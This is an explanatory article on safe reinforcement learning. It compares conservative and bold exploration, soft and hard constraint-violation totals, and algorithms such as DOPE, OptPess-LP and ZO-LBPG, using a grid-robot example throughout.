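# Conservative and Bold Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning: Effects on Constraint Violations

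## Safe reinforcement learning and how violations are counted

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trying actions and seeing what follows. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings, picks an action and receives a number, the reward. The state then changes and the next step begins. The agent's policy is the rule by which it picks an action in each state. The rule may involve chance, such as turning left with probability 0.7 and right with probability 0.3. Most of the theory divides learning into episodes. In each episode the agent runs through the task once. It then returns to the start and tries again, usually with a policy it has revised based on what happened. It looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward per episode.

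At first the agent does not know which actions earn high reward. It can exploit what it has learned by repeating the best action found so far, or explore by trying something whose value is uncertain. The agent may settle on a mediocre routine if it explores too little, but exploring too much means repeatedly giving up reward. In a video game, a bad experiment loses some points. Safe reinforcement learning deals with tasks in which a bad experiment can also break something or hurt someone.

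For example, a delivery robot might have to cross a five-by-five grid from the left end of the middle row to the right end, in at most ten moves per episode. It gets 10 points for arriving and loses 1 for each move. Two squares in the middle row are flooded, and each time the robot drives through one of them there is a 50% chance of one unit of damage. The straight route takes four moves, scores 6 points and causes one unit of damage on average. A detour through the dry row above takes six moves, scores 4 points and causes no damage. The robot has none of these figures at the start.

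One remedy is to subtract a penalty for damage from the reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that safety is more than another reward term, because a violation may be rare but catastrophic, and may be unacceptable even during training. The penalty is also hard to set, as the grid example shows. If each unit of damage subtracts λ points, the straight route is worth 6 − λ and the detour 4, so the robot switches from always driving straight to never doing so as λ rises past 2. Near that threshold, a small error in λ can reverse the robot's behaviour, and the designer cannot tell from λ alone how much damage to expect.

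### The constrained Markov decision process

The usual alternative is to keep reward and cost apart and put a limit on the cost. The standard framework for this is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, trace to Eitan Altman's work of 1999. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. With reward $r$, cost $c$, episodes of $H$ steps and a limit $d$, the agent has to solve

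$$\max_{\pi}\; V_r^{\pi}=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h,a_h)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_c^{\pi}=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H} c(s_h,a_h)\Big]\le d .$$

In words: among all policies π whose expected cost per episode is at most $d$, find the one with the highest expected reward.

Suppose the robot's owner sets $d$ at half a unit of damage per episode. Always driving straight breaks the limit, and always taking the detour earns less reward than the limit allows. The best permitted policy is to toss a fair coin at the first square and take the straight route on heads. Its expected damage is 0.5 and its expected reward is 5. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020) stress in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* that the best policy in a CMDP may have to be random, so the usual method of working backwards from the last step and choosing the single best action in each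 state can fail.

Slack is the amount by which a safe policy's cost falls below the limit. The detour has a slack of 0.5, and the coin-tossing policy has none. The largest slack that any policy achieves is the Slater constant of the problem. An agent whose known route costs much less than the limit can mix in some moves of unknown cost and still stay within the limit. Many theorems assume only that a policy with some slack exists. Others assume that the agent knows such a policy from the start. *DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021), for example, gives its algorithm a safe baseline policy and that policy's exact expected cost, which is a much stronger assumption.

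### What the limit applies to

The coin-tossing robot stays within its limit on expected cost, but one episode in eight ends with two units of damage, four times the limit. This can happen because the limit applies to the average cost over many runs of the same policy, so any single run can exceed it.

*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives a small example of how damage can vary between episodes when only its average is limited. One action brings a unit of reward and a unit of damage each time the agent takes it, and another ends both. If total damage must never exceed 5, the best policy takes the damaging action exactly five times and then stops. If only expected damage is limited to 5, the best policy takes the damaging action with probability 5/6 at every turn. This policy also averages five units of damage, but by simple arithmetic about one episode in six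 has none and about one in three has more than five.

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) collects seven ways of writing a safety limit. Some cap the expected total cost over an episode, as above, and some cap the probability of ever entering an unsafe state. The strictest require the cost to stay within its threshold at every step, with certainty. Kushwaha and colleagues give the torque on a robot arm as a case for the strict version, since exceeding the actuator's limit even once can ruin the hardware. Another of their examples is a car's distance from other vehicles.

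A cost limit at every step changes which actions count as safe. In *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026) call an action safe only if its own mean cost is within the threshold and every state it can lead to still offers a safe action. They determine which actions are safe by working backwards from the end of the episode. An action can therefore be unsafe even if it has no cost itself. If a one-way ramp on the grid led down to a dry square with water on every side, rolling down the ramp would be unsafe even though the robot would still be dry at the bottom. Because the threshold applies to the mean cost, a safe action can still cause damage. With a step limit of 0.2, a shallow puddle that damages the robot one time in ten is acceptable.

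Any of these limits can apply either to the final policy or to every policy used during training. This distinction matters more than the exact form of the limit when choosing between cautious and bold exploration. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that many well-known CMDP algorithms ensure safety only once they have converged and may break the limit while learning. That is tolerable for a robot training in a simulator, where crashes do no damage, but much less so on a factory floor. The paper therefore requires $V_c^{\pi_k}\le d$ for the policy $\pi_k$ of every episode $k$. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) likewise accepts poor reward during learning but not poor safety.

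Meeting the strict requirement takes prior knowledge. Vignola and colleagues note that without some assumption about how the world works, no policy can be certified as safe, so an agent that starts with no knowledge cannot guarantee a first episode without violations. The alternative is to accept some violations and keep the total small. *SHAPO* (Mani, Pequignot and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach to algorithms that begin with a random policy. Its main aim is to reduce the cost summed over all the policies used in training. It also aims to avoid policies that have a low average cost but occasionally produce a run with a very high one.

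### Regret and the two ways of adding up violations

Once violations are a matter of degree, somebody has to add them up. The corresponding sum for reward is regret, the total reward lost during learning compared with the best policy that respects the limits. Over $K$ episodes,

$$\mathrm{Regret}(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(V_r^{*}-V_r^{\pi_k}\big),$$

where $V_r^{*}$ is the expected reward of that best policy, 5 in the grid. Theorists look for regret that grows more slowly than the number of episodes, since the average loss per episode then shrinks towards zero. Regret equal to the square root of $K$ would come to 10 after 100 episodes and 100 after 10,000, so the loss per episode would fall from 0.1 to 0.01.

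Regret can be negative when there are limits because, as Efroni and colleagues explain, a policy that breaks the limit can earn more than the best policy that keeps it. For example, a robot that always drives straight through the water earns 6 per episode against the benchmark of 5, so its regret after 100 episodes is −100. A regret figure is therefore uninformative without a violation figure beside it, unless one defines regret only for learners whose every policy is safe, as Bura and colleagues and Wendl and colleagues do.

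There are two common totals for violation. Soft violation adds up cost minus limit, whatever its sign:

$$\mathrm{Soft}(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(V_c^{\pi_k}-d\big).$$

Hard violation adds up only the excesses, writing $[x]_+$ for the larger of $x$ and zero:

$$\mathrm{Hard}(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[V_c^{\pi_k}-d\big]_+ .$$

When the limit applies at every step, the sum runs over all steps of all episodes and uses each step's cost instead of $V_c^{\pi_k}$. Papers also call the soft total "weak" or "cumulative", and the hard total "strong" or "positive".

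Wei, Liu and Ying (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints*, give an example that shows how much soft and hard violation totals can differ. The limit is zero, and each episode has one cost, which is −1 in odd episodes and +1 in even ones. Over 100 episodes, the soft violation is 50 × (−1) + 50 × (+1) = 0 because the negative costs cancel the positive ones. The hard violation is 50 because it includes only the costs from the 50 episodes that broke the limit. After 1,000 episodes, the soft violation is still zero and the hard violation is 500.

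A standard method produces this pattern by adjusting λ, the weight on damage, which is known as a Lagrange multiplier. The agent raises λ after an episode that exceeds the limit and lowers it after one that stays below. Suppose the grid robot starts with λ at 2.01 and changes it by a tenth of the excess after each episode. At 2.01 the robot takes the detour, finishes 0.5 under the limit and lowers λ to 1.96. At 1.96 it drives straight, finishes 0.5 over and raises λ back to 2.01. The two routes then alternate forever. After 100 episodes the robot's soft violation is zero, and so is its regret, since the 6s and 4s average 5, but its hard violation is 25 and still growing.

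Efroni and colleagues ran into this problem in their proofs. They could bound the hard total for algorithms that plan directly with the limit, but only the soft total for those that adjust a multiplier, and they left the stronger guarantee for the latter as an open question. A bound on hard violation also bounds soft violation, but not the reverse. A familiar remedy is to have the agent aim for a stricter limit than the real one. Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, explain why this works for the soft total but does not carry over to the hard total. In the soft total, caution built up over the whole run can offset the excesses of the whole run, whereas for the hard total the margin has to cover the error in each episode separately.

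The soft total also doesn't depend on when violations occur. An agent can exceed the limit badly at the start and then stay far enough below it to cancel the excess. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2025) uses the positive total to rule out this cancellation. The soft total is a fair measure for a quantity that does average out, such as energy drawn from a battery that recharges, but not for harm that later caution cannot undo, such as a drug overdose. Zuo, Wang and He give the examples of automated anaesthesia, where a few severe breaches may do irreversible harm, and power grids, where violations build up mechanical and thermal stress.

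Hard violation can also miss damage. The alternating robot and the one that tosses a coin every morning both drive through the water in about half of their episodes and suffer the same damage on average. Yet the alternating robot's hard violation is 25, while the coin-tosser's is zero because the expected cost of its policy is exactly 0.5 in every episode. The difference comes entirely from averaging over the coin toss before comparing the cost with the limit. Counting by the step removes it. With a step limit of 0.2, each of the two flooded squares on the straight route adds an excess of 0.3, so 50 wet trips add up to 30 for the alternating robot, and the coin-tosser's expected total is also 30. A low hard violation over episodes therefore does not guarantee that the robot stays dry, and comparing the bounds of two theorems requires checking which limit each one refers to.

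Other counts include the number of consecutive violations. No simple total distinguishes minor damage from irreversible damage.

### Confidence bounds and the two strategies

How should the agent treat a square whose cost it does not yet know? Nearly all the theory starts from a confidence bound, the highest or lowest value that is still plausible given the data. The simplest comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a result of 1963 about averages of independent observations. If the damage at each visit lies between 0 and 1, and the robot has visited a square $n$ times and recorded an average damage $\hat c$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true mean $c$ satisfies

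$$\hat c-w\;\le\; c\;\le\;\hat c+w,\qquad w=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

At 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), $w$ is about 0.43 after 10 visits, 0.14 after 100 and 0.04 after 1,000. Halving the uncertainty takes four times as many visits.

Two opposite rules follow from this interval. Under conservative exploration, the agent takes an action only if its highest plausible cost is within the per-step limit τ, so that $\hat c+w\le\tau$. Under bold exploration, the agent may take any action whose lowest plausible cost is within the limit, so that $\hat c-w\le\tau$. Researchers also call the conservative rule pessimistic and the bold rule aggressive or optimistic about safety.

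The table applies both rules, with a step limit of 0.2, to the shallow puddle (true mean damage 0.1, so safe) and a flooded square (true mean damage 0.5, so unsafe). For simplicity, the recorded average is assumed to equal the true mean.

| Visits so far | Square | Plausible mean damage | Conservative rule | Bold rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | either | 0 to 1 | avoid | may enter |
| 10 | puddle | 0 to 0.53 | avoid | may enter |
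| 10 | flooded | 0.07 to 0.93 | avoid | may enter |
| 25 | puddle | 0 to 0.37 | avoid | may enter |
| 25 | flooded | 0.23 to 0.77 | avoid | avoid |
| 200 | puddle | 0.00 to 0.20 | may enter | may enter |
| 200 | flooded | 0.40 to 0.60 | avoid | avoid |

As long as the intervals contain the true values, a conservative agent never enters an unsafe square, but it may avoid a safe one indefinitely. A bold agent will enter unsafe squares until the evidence against them is strong enough, but it never wrongly rules out a safe one. Zuo, Stradi and colleagues use a bold rule and prove that, with high probability, the actions it allows always include every safe one.

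The robot needs about 185 visits to the puddle before the puddle can pass the conservative rule's test, but the rule forbids those visits. The information must instead come from a simulator, old records, squares that behave alike, or the slack of a safe policy that the agent already has. An agent that has none of these and no safe place to start cannot apply the rule.

The bold agent enters the flooded square about 21 times before ruling it out. Each visit adds an excess of 0.3, for a total violation of about 6. A square only slightly over the limit leads to a larger total violation. If the true mean were 0.3, each visit would add an excess of just 0.1, but the agent would need about 185 visits to rule the square out, and the total would be about 18. The number of visits grows with the inverse square of the distance from the limit, and Zuo, Stradi and colleagues base their measure of how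 hard a problem's hazards are to identify on that inverse square.

Real algorithms need wider intervals than these, because the bounds have to hold for every state, action and step at once, throughout learning. Bura and colleagues replace $w$ with $\sqrt{2\ln(6SAHK/\delta)/n}$, where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions. For this grid, with 25 squares, four moves, ten steps and 1,000 episodes, that raises the number of visits needed from 185 to about 3,700. Cautious algorithms are slow in practice largely because of that logarithm and the constants around it.

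When the limit applies to a whole episode, the same idea applies to policies. The agent keeps a set of models of the world that still fit the data. A conservative agent uses a policy only if its expected cost is within $d$ under the worst of these models, while a bold agent requires this only under the best. Bura and colleagues warn that a bold agent's policy can satisfy the limit in the favourable model the agent has picked but break it in the real world. Their own algorithm adds a penalty to every estimated cost, with a larger penalty for actions it has tried less often. Like many conservative methods, it is also optimistic about reward. "Conservative" and "bold" describe how an agent treats uncertain costs, and either kind of agent may seek out uncertain rewards.

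### Two questions about early risk

Wei and colleagues argue that an agent with no initial knowledge of safe actions should explore aggressively in the initial periods, because it has to learn which actions are unsafe in any case and doing so early can make most later periods safer and more efficient. This contradicts the common-sense conservative rule that an agent should limit violations by avoiding any action that might be one.

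They claim that early risk shortens learning and that it lowers the final total of violations. The first claim can be true when the second is false. Suppose a bold robot breaks its limit in each of its first 50 episodes and never again, while a careful robot breaks its limit once in every ten episodes for as long as it runs, and all the violations are the same size. The bold robot has learned faster, but after 100 episodes it has 50 violations and the careful robot has 10. Their totals are equal after 500 episodes, and after 1,000 the bold robot still has 50 while the careful robot has 100. Whether early risk lowers the total therefore depends on how long the robots run.

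A third robot starts with the dry detour as a known safe route and leaves it only for moves that pass the conservative rule. If its confidence bounds hold, it has zero violations after any number of episodes. A robot that takes risks early may still learn faster, but it cannot have fewer violations. Bold exploration can lower the total only where cautious exploration also breaks the limit, because the agent has no known safe place to start or because its cautious estimates are wrong.

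## Conservative exploration from a known safe starting point

An agent cannot guarantee a first episode without violations unless it starts with some knowledge of what is safe. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024) give this reason in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning* for supplying the agent with a safe baseline policy and its exact expected cost. In the grid, somebody would have to tell the robot that the dry detour exists and causes no damage.

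The prior knowledge can also be a set of safe starting states and an assumption about how quickly conditions change from one state to the next. A safe set suits a limit that must hold at every step, while a baseline policy suits a limit on the expected cost of an episode. Algorithms that start from a safe set also work quite differently from those that start from a baseline policy.

To learn without violating constraints, an agent needs to know a safe policy at the start. In *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) prove that an agent can learn with no violations, with high probability, if it knows a policy whose cost is strictly below the limit. If the agent knows only that such a policy exists and what its cost is, their alternative algorithm breaks the limit in the early episodes, but its soft violation stays below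 a constant however long it runs.

### Spending the slack

The baseline has to cost strictly less than the limit because the agent pays for its experiments out of the difference. Suppose the limit is an expected cost of 0.5 per round. In each round the agent either follows the baseline, which costs $b$ on average, or tries a new action that might cost as much as 1. If it tries the action with probability $p$, the worst possible expected cost is $p+(1-p)b$, which stays within the limit as long as

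$$p\;\le\;\frac{0.5-b}{1-b}.$$

The numerator is the slack. The agent can try the action in 37.5% of rounds when the baseline's cost is 0.2, but in only 9.1% when it is 0.45.

Now suppose the action is safe, with a true mean cost of 0.4. By Hoeffding's inequality, the agent needs 265 trials to estimate that mean to within 0.1 with 99% confidence. The action passes the conservative rule on its own only after those trials, which take about 710 rounds with the low-cost baseline and about 2,900 with the high-cost one. The agent can shorten this wait by raising $p$ as the action's highest plausible cost falls. If the recorded average equals the true mean throughout, the wait drops to roughly 340 rounds with the low-cost baseline and 700 with the high-cost one, which is still about twice as long.

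All of this depends on knowing that the action's cost is at most 1. If the maximum were 100, the agent with the low-cost baseline could try the action in only 0.3% of rounds, and even 265 trials would take about 88,000 rounds.

### How OptPess-LP and DOPE choose a policy

OptPess-LP, the zero-violation algorithm of Liu and colleagues, applies this kind of mixing to a whole decision process. Before each episode, the agent takes four steps.

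1. It counts how often it has tried each action in each state at each step of the episode. From these records it estimates the average reward, the average cost and the chance of each next state.
2. It adds a penalty to every estimated cost and a bonus to every estimated reward. Both are largest for the actions it has tried least.
3. It works out what the baseline would cost according to the penalised estimates. If the answer is at or above the midpoint between the baseline's true cost and the limit, it runs the baseline for this episode.
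4. Otherwise it considers every policy whose penalised cost is within the limit, and runs the one with the highest reward including bonuses. It finds this policy by linear programming, a standard method for maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints.

The penalty on an action tried $n$ times is

$$(1+HS)\sqrt{\frac{Z}{n}},\qquad Z=\ln\frac{16S^2AHK}{\delta}.$$

The 1 in the bracket covers the error in the action's own cost, and the $HS$ covers errors in predicting the next state. The estimated probability of each of the $S$ possible next states may be off by $\sqrt{Z/n}$, and reaching a different state can change the cost of the rest of the episode by up to $H$.

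At the start, the baseline fails the test in step 3. The agent runs it anyway, because the baseline was already known to be safe. Each run improves the agent's estimates along the baseline's route, until the baseline passes. Slightly different policies then pass too, such as one that takes the detour on most days and the straight route on a few, and the agent can start to learn about the rest of the grid.

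That can take a very long time. The detour in the grid has a cost of zero, so with a limit of 0.5, the penalties on its six moves must add up to less than 0.25. With 25 squares and ten steps, the bracketed term in the formula above equals 251. At 95% confidence, the robot would therefore drive the detour for about 1.3 billion episodes before trying anything else.

DOPE, the algorithm of Bura and colleagues, follows the same plan with two changes. Its penalty takes account of how predictable each move has been. If $\hat p$ is the estimated probability of a particular next state, DOPE allows for an error of

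$$\sqrt{\frac{4\hat p(1-\hat p)L}{n}}+\frac{14L}{3n},$$

where $L$ is a logarithm similar to $Z$. For a next state that has never occurred, $\hat p$ is zero and only the last term remains, which shrinks with $n$ rather than with its square root. Every move in the grid has a predictable result, so the detour would pass DOPE's test after about half a million episodes instead of 1.3 billion.

DOPE's other change is optimism about the model. OptPess-LP checks a policy's cost in one estimated model. DOPE searches all the models that still fit the data, and picks a policy and a model together to maximise reward while keeping the penalised cost in that model within the limit. More policies pass this test because each has to pass in only one plausible model. The policies remain safe because the penalty covers the largest possible gap between the cost in the chosen model and the cost in the real world.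 DOPE also replaces the repeated test of the baseline with a precalculated number of baseline episodes.

Yu and colleagues found a minor flaw in DOPE's proof. The proof requires that the penalty never rise as data accumulate, but the penalty depends on estimated probabilities and can rise when those estimates change. They repaired the proof with a larger penalty that never rises. Because this penalty ignores how predictable the moves are, the robot on the grid would have to drive the detour for about 180 million episodes.

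### Regret and the division by slack

The same paper introduces DOPE+, which has a tighter penalty. DOPE's penalty allows for an estimation error at any single step to change the remaining cost by as much as $H$. Errors at every step cannot all have this effect, because the total cost of an episode is at most $H$. DOPE+ therefore bounds the variance accumulated over an episode by about $2H^2$, rather than the $H^3$ given by the cruder argument.

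The table compares the three algorithms, all of which have zero violations with high probability. It omits constants and logarithms. Δ is the baseline's slack, and the last column applies when Δ is below 1.

| Algorithm | Regret after $K$ episodes | Episodes spent on the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| OptPess-LP | $\frac{H^3}{\Delta}\sqrt{S^3AK}$ | $\frac{H^4S^3A}{\Delta^2}$ |
| DOPE | $\frac{H^3}{\Delta}\sqrt{S^2AK}$ | $\frac{H^4S^2A}{\Delta^2}$ |
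| DOPE+ | $\frac{H^{2.5}}{\Delta}\sqrt{S^2AK}$ | $\frac{H^3S^2A}{\Delta^2}$ |

In a grid of 25 squares, DOPE's regret bound is lower than OptPess-LP's by a factor of 5, the square root of the number of states $S$. DOPE+ lowers the bound by another factor of about 3 when episodes have ten steps. No algorithm can guarantee regret of a lower order than $H^{1.5}\sqrt{SAK}$, even without a safety limit.

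The agent runs the baseline until its uncertainty falls below the slack Δ. Halving Δ makes this phase four times as long.

After that, the slack $\Delta$ determines how much reward the agent loses by being cautious. Suppose the best safe policy has a cost exactly at the limit, and the penalty adds $w$ to it. The policy then fails the test, but the agent can still follow it part of the time and the baseline for the rest. The baseline's share has to be about $w/(w+\Delta)$. Each episode on the baseline gives up at most $H$ points of reward, so the loss per episode is at most about $Hw/\Delta$. Summed over $K$ episodes, the uncertainty $w$ grows like $\sqrt K$, which gives the $\sqrt K/\Delta$ in the table. This mixture appears only in the proofs, and the algorithms never compute it. To make up for the loss, they divide the bonus on uncertain rewards by $\Delta$, so an agent with little slack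 has a stronger incentive to use it on actions it has rarely tried.

It is not known whether the $\sqrt K$ term has to be divided by the slack. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) lists this as an open question for every existing algorithm of this type, including its own. The known lower bound, from a simpler problem with one step per episode, contains a separate $1/\Delta^2$ term. Some extra regret therefore seems unavoidable when slack is small, though perhaps only a fixed amount that doesn't grow with the number of episodes.

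The evidence is firmer for the policy an algorithm returns at the end. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, study how many episodes it takes to learn a nearly optimal final policy. If that policy may exceed the limit by a small amount ε, learning takes about $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, as many as with no limit at all. If it may not exceed the limit, learning takes about $SAH^5/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$, where ζ is the Slater constant. With ten steps per episode, the strict requirement takes 400 times as many episodes when the Slater constant is 0.5, and 40,000 times as many when it is 0.05. Both results allow violations during training, so they do not show how many episodes learning would take if every episode had to stay within the limit. They do show that, even with violations allowed during training, a strictly safe final policy takes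 many more episodes to learn when the Slater constant is small.

### What the experiments found

Bura and colleagues tested DOPE against OptPess-LP and against OptCMDP, a bold algorithm that may break the limit while learning. They used three small simulated tasks and averaged 20 runs of each.

- In the simplest task, three states form a circle, and at each of six steps the agent moves on or stays put. Staying uses one unit of cost, with a limit of three per episode.
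- In a video-streaming task, a base station chooses between a fast service, which delivers a packet 90% of the time, and a slow one, which does so 10% of the time. The aim is to keep the viewer's buffer from running empty while using the fast service in at most five of ten steps on average.
- In a stock-keeping task, a shop with room for six items decides how much to order on each of seven days, with a limit on the week's total costs.

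The baseline in each task was the best policy for a stricter limit, either a tenth or a fifth of the real one. The main text and the appendix are inconsistent about which tasks used which fraction. These baselines stayed well below the real limit and earned little reward.

Neither DOPE nor OptPess-LP violated a limit in any task, while OptCMDP did so often. The two safe algorithms differed in how fast they learned. DOPE's regret grew linearly while it ran the baseline, then slowed to the square-root growth that the theory predicts. OptPess-LP ran the baseline for so long that its regret kept growing linearly, and in the stock-keeping task this growth never slowed within the run. Bura and colleagues call its performance "singularly bad" and blame excessive pessimism about cost, which discourages exploration. OptCMDP had the lowest regret in the streaming and stock-keeping tasks, as one would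 expect from an algorithm that explores without first running a baseline.

They credit DOPE's advantage to its optimism about both the reward and the model. OptPess-LP also has a reward bonus, so only the optimism about the model is new, and it lets policies pass the cost test sooner. But the experiment does not isolate this effect, because each algorithm used the confidence intervals from its own paper. The grid calculation above suggests that DOPE's narrower intervals could account for much of the gap by themselves, at least where moves have predictable results. Testing OptPess-LP with DOPE's intervals would have settled the question.

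They also ran DOPE with different baselines. Less conservative baselines gave somewhat lower regret, even though they have less slack and therefore a worse bound in the table. This is probably because they earn more reward while the agent has to follow them. The regret bounds don't reflect this tradeoff between slack and reward because they assume that each baseline episode could lose the maximum.

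Yu and colleagues compared DOPE+ with DOPE on a modified three-state task with 30 steps per episode, over 200,000 episodes and five runs. DOPE+ had lower regret, and neither algorithm violated the constraint. All of these tasks are very small. The number of episodes spent on the baseline grows with the square or cube of the number of states, so none of the three algorithms is practical for a robot with a camera.

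### How rarely the agent needs the baseline

Kitamura and colleagues remove the dependence on the number of states. They assume a linear CMDP, in which a known list of $m$ features describes each state and action, and the probability of each next state is a weighted sum of those features with unknown weights. The agent can then apply what it learns about one state to all states with similar features, so it has to learn only about the features.

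In the one-step version of the problem, their agent runs the baseline only when its uncertainty about the baseline's cost exceeds half the slack. Each run provides data about that cost, so the uncertainty soon falls below that threshold. They prove that the number of baseline runs grows at most with the logarithm of the total number of rounds. Going from 1,000 rounds to a million only doubles the logarithm.

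The full problem is harder because the agent cannot solve the linear program of OptPess-LP or DOPE when there are too many states to list. Instead it uses a family of policies with a single adjustable weight on safety. A low weight favours reward and exploration, and a high weight favours staying within the limit. The agent looks for the lowest weight at which the policy's pessimistic cost is acceptable, by repeatedly halving the range in which that weight must lie. If even the highest weight fails, it runs the baseline. The number of baseline episodes is at most of the order of

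$$\frac{m^3H^4}{\Delta^2}\,\ln\frac{KH}{\delta},$$

and there are no violations, with high probability. The best earlier algorithm for linear CMDPs allowed violations and needed a computing time of order $K^H$, which for 1,000 ten-step episodes is $10^{30}$. The new one takes a manageable amount of time that doesn't depend on the number of states.

OptPess-LP and DOPE also stop using the baseline after a number of episodes that is at most logarithmic in $K$, so the advance here is handling many states. This bound can still be large, because the factor in front of the logarithm contains $H^4$ and $1/\Delta^2$. With ten features, ten steps and a slack of 0.5, that factor is 40 million.

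### Growing a safe region outwards

The algorithms described so far limit an average, so the agent can occasionally take an unsafe action and make up for it elsewhere. If the limit must hold in every state, the agent can't offset violations this way. It must determine that a state is safe before entering it, so it needs a way to assess states it has never visited.

Conservative methods usually assume continuity, meaning that nearby states have similar costs. Suppose a robot can drive through water up to 10 cm deep, and the depth changes by at most 3 cm per metre. If it measures 4 cm where it stands, everything within 2 metres is safe. It drives 2 metres, measures 7 cm, and can go 1 metre further in any direction. The known safe region grows outwards from the starting point as the robot takes more measurements.

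Many methods replace the fixed slope with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that uses measurements at some points to give an estimate and a margin of error at all others. The margin widens with distance from the measurements. SafeOpt, a 2015 algorithm, uses such a model to tune the settings of a system such as a robot's controller. It starts with settings known to be safe and adds others once their worst plausible result is acceptable. It tests safe settings that might be the best or might enlarge the safe set, giving priority to those with the widest margin of error.

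SafeMDP applies the idea to an agent that has to travel between states. A state counts as safe to explore only if the agent can reach it through safe states and get back, which rules out the dry square at the bottom of the one-way ramp. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) describes the method as exploring the reachable part of the environment and gaining statistical confidence about states it has not yet visited.

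"Reachable" is an important restriction. If a trench 15 cm deep runs across the yard, the robot's steps get shorter as the water depth approaches 10 cm, and it stops at the edge. Even if there is a dry, much faster route on the other side, the robot will never find it, because every path there leads through water that is too deep.

An agent with a limit on average cost, by contrast, can use its slack to cross the trench now and then if the trench damages the robot but doesn't destroy it. The regret bounds above guarantee that such an agent eventually collects nearly as much reward as the best policy that respects the limit. A region-growing method has no such guarantee and can at most find the best policy within the region it can reach.

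Yang and colleagues work out how large that region can become. Their agent starts with an uncertain model, which lists every next state that might follow from each action in each state. A feasible zone is a set of state-action pairs that cannot lead to a violation under this model. Every possible next state must satisfy the limit and have at least one action inside the zone. A less uncertain model lists fewer possible next states and therefore allows a larger zone.

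The agent alternates between finding the largest feasible zone under its current lists and shortening those lists with everything it can learn inside that zone. For actions in the zone, it observes what happens and crosses out all other possibilities. For actions outside the zone, it crosses out any result that would require a more abrupt change than the continuity assumption permits. The shorter lists may allow a larger zone, and the process repeats.

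Yang and colleagues prove that the zone never shrinks and the lists never grow. With finitely many states and actions, the process stops after a finite number of rounds, at a point they call the equilibrium of safe exploration. The agent can't enlarge the zone further because it would need a better model, which would itself require a larger zone.

They also prove that some form of continuity is necessary. All the data come from inside the safe zone, so the zone can grow only if those data show that something outside it is safe. Earlier papers had mostly relied on intuition to justify assuming continuity.

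The equilibrium zone can be smaller than the truly safe region. The continuity assumption may be too weak to certify the next state even where there is no trench. If the safe region is split into separate pieces, the process will probably fill only the piece where it started. To explore another piece, the agent has to start again inside it, which for the robot means that somebody has to carry it there.

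The theory covers only environments in which an action always has the same result. Finding the shortest lists is also computationally intractable in general, so the practical algorithm removes only the possibilities it can rule out quickly. In experiments on classic control tasks, the algorithm enlarged the zone without any violations and reached equilibrium within a few rounds.

### Small steps instead of a fallback

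The remaining approach starts from a safe policy and changes it gradually, so that no single change can use up the slack left in the safety constraint. It has no baseline to return to and no map of safe states. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers use to adjust a language model to people's preferences.

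The policy here is the language model, and people judge its answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. The aim is to find the most helpful policy whose expected harmlessness stays above one or more thresholds. The margin is how far expected harmlessness is above a threshold, and it serves as the slack. The method assumes the developer has a starting model with a known positive margin on every threshold.

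The algorithm explores when it looks for a direction in which to improve. It nudges the model's parameters in many random directions, generates answers with each nudged version, and has people compare these with the original answers. Because people see these answers too, Chen and colleagues require every nudged version to respect the thresholds, whereas most safety guarantees would cover only the sequence of main policies.

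The algorithm, called ZO-LBPG, maximises

$$V_r(\theta)+\eta\sum_i \ln\big(\text{margin}_i(\theta)\big),$$

where θ stands for the model's parameters, $V_r$ is expected helpfulness and η is a small positive number. The logarithm acts as a barrier because it falls towards minus infinity as a margin approaches zero. Its pull away from a threshold is proportional to one divided by the margin, so it is 50 times stronger at a margin of 0.01 than at 0.5.

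A large step could still cross the barrier. The algorithm therefore calculates the lowest plausible value of each margin and the fastest rate at which the planned change could plausibly reduce it, then takes a step small enough that no margin can lose more than half its value. A margin of 0.4, for example, stays at 0.2 or above after one step. Repeated halving could still bring a margin arbitrarily close to zero, but the barrier pushes the policy away from the limit before that happens. The proof shows that, with high probability, no margin falls below a fixed floor. The nudges are small enough that the margins of each exploratory policy stay at or above half that floor.

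The floor shrinks exponentially with the number of thresholds, and with three thresholds it is at most about a hundred-thousandth of η. The algorithm has to measure margins very precisely to stay above it, which takes a great many human judgments. According to the theory, halving the permitted error in the final policy multiplies the number of judgments by about 256.

Chen and colleagues first compared ZO-LBPG with a method that adjusts Lagrange multipliers. They used an artificial problem with six states, three actions and three thresholds, and ran it with ten random seeds. Of the multiplier method's policies, 66.6% broke a threshold when the judgments had little noise, and 68.9% did when they had more. None of ZO-LBPG's policies broke a threshold, and the closest any exploratory policy came to one was 0.048. The multiplier method came closer to the best achievable reward.

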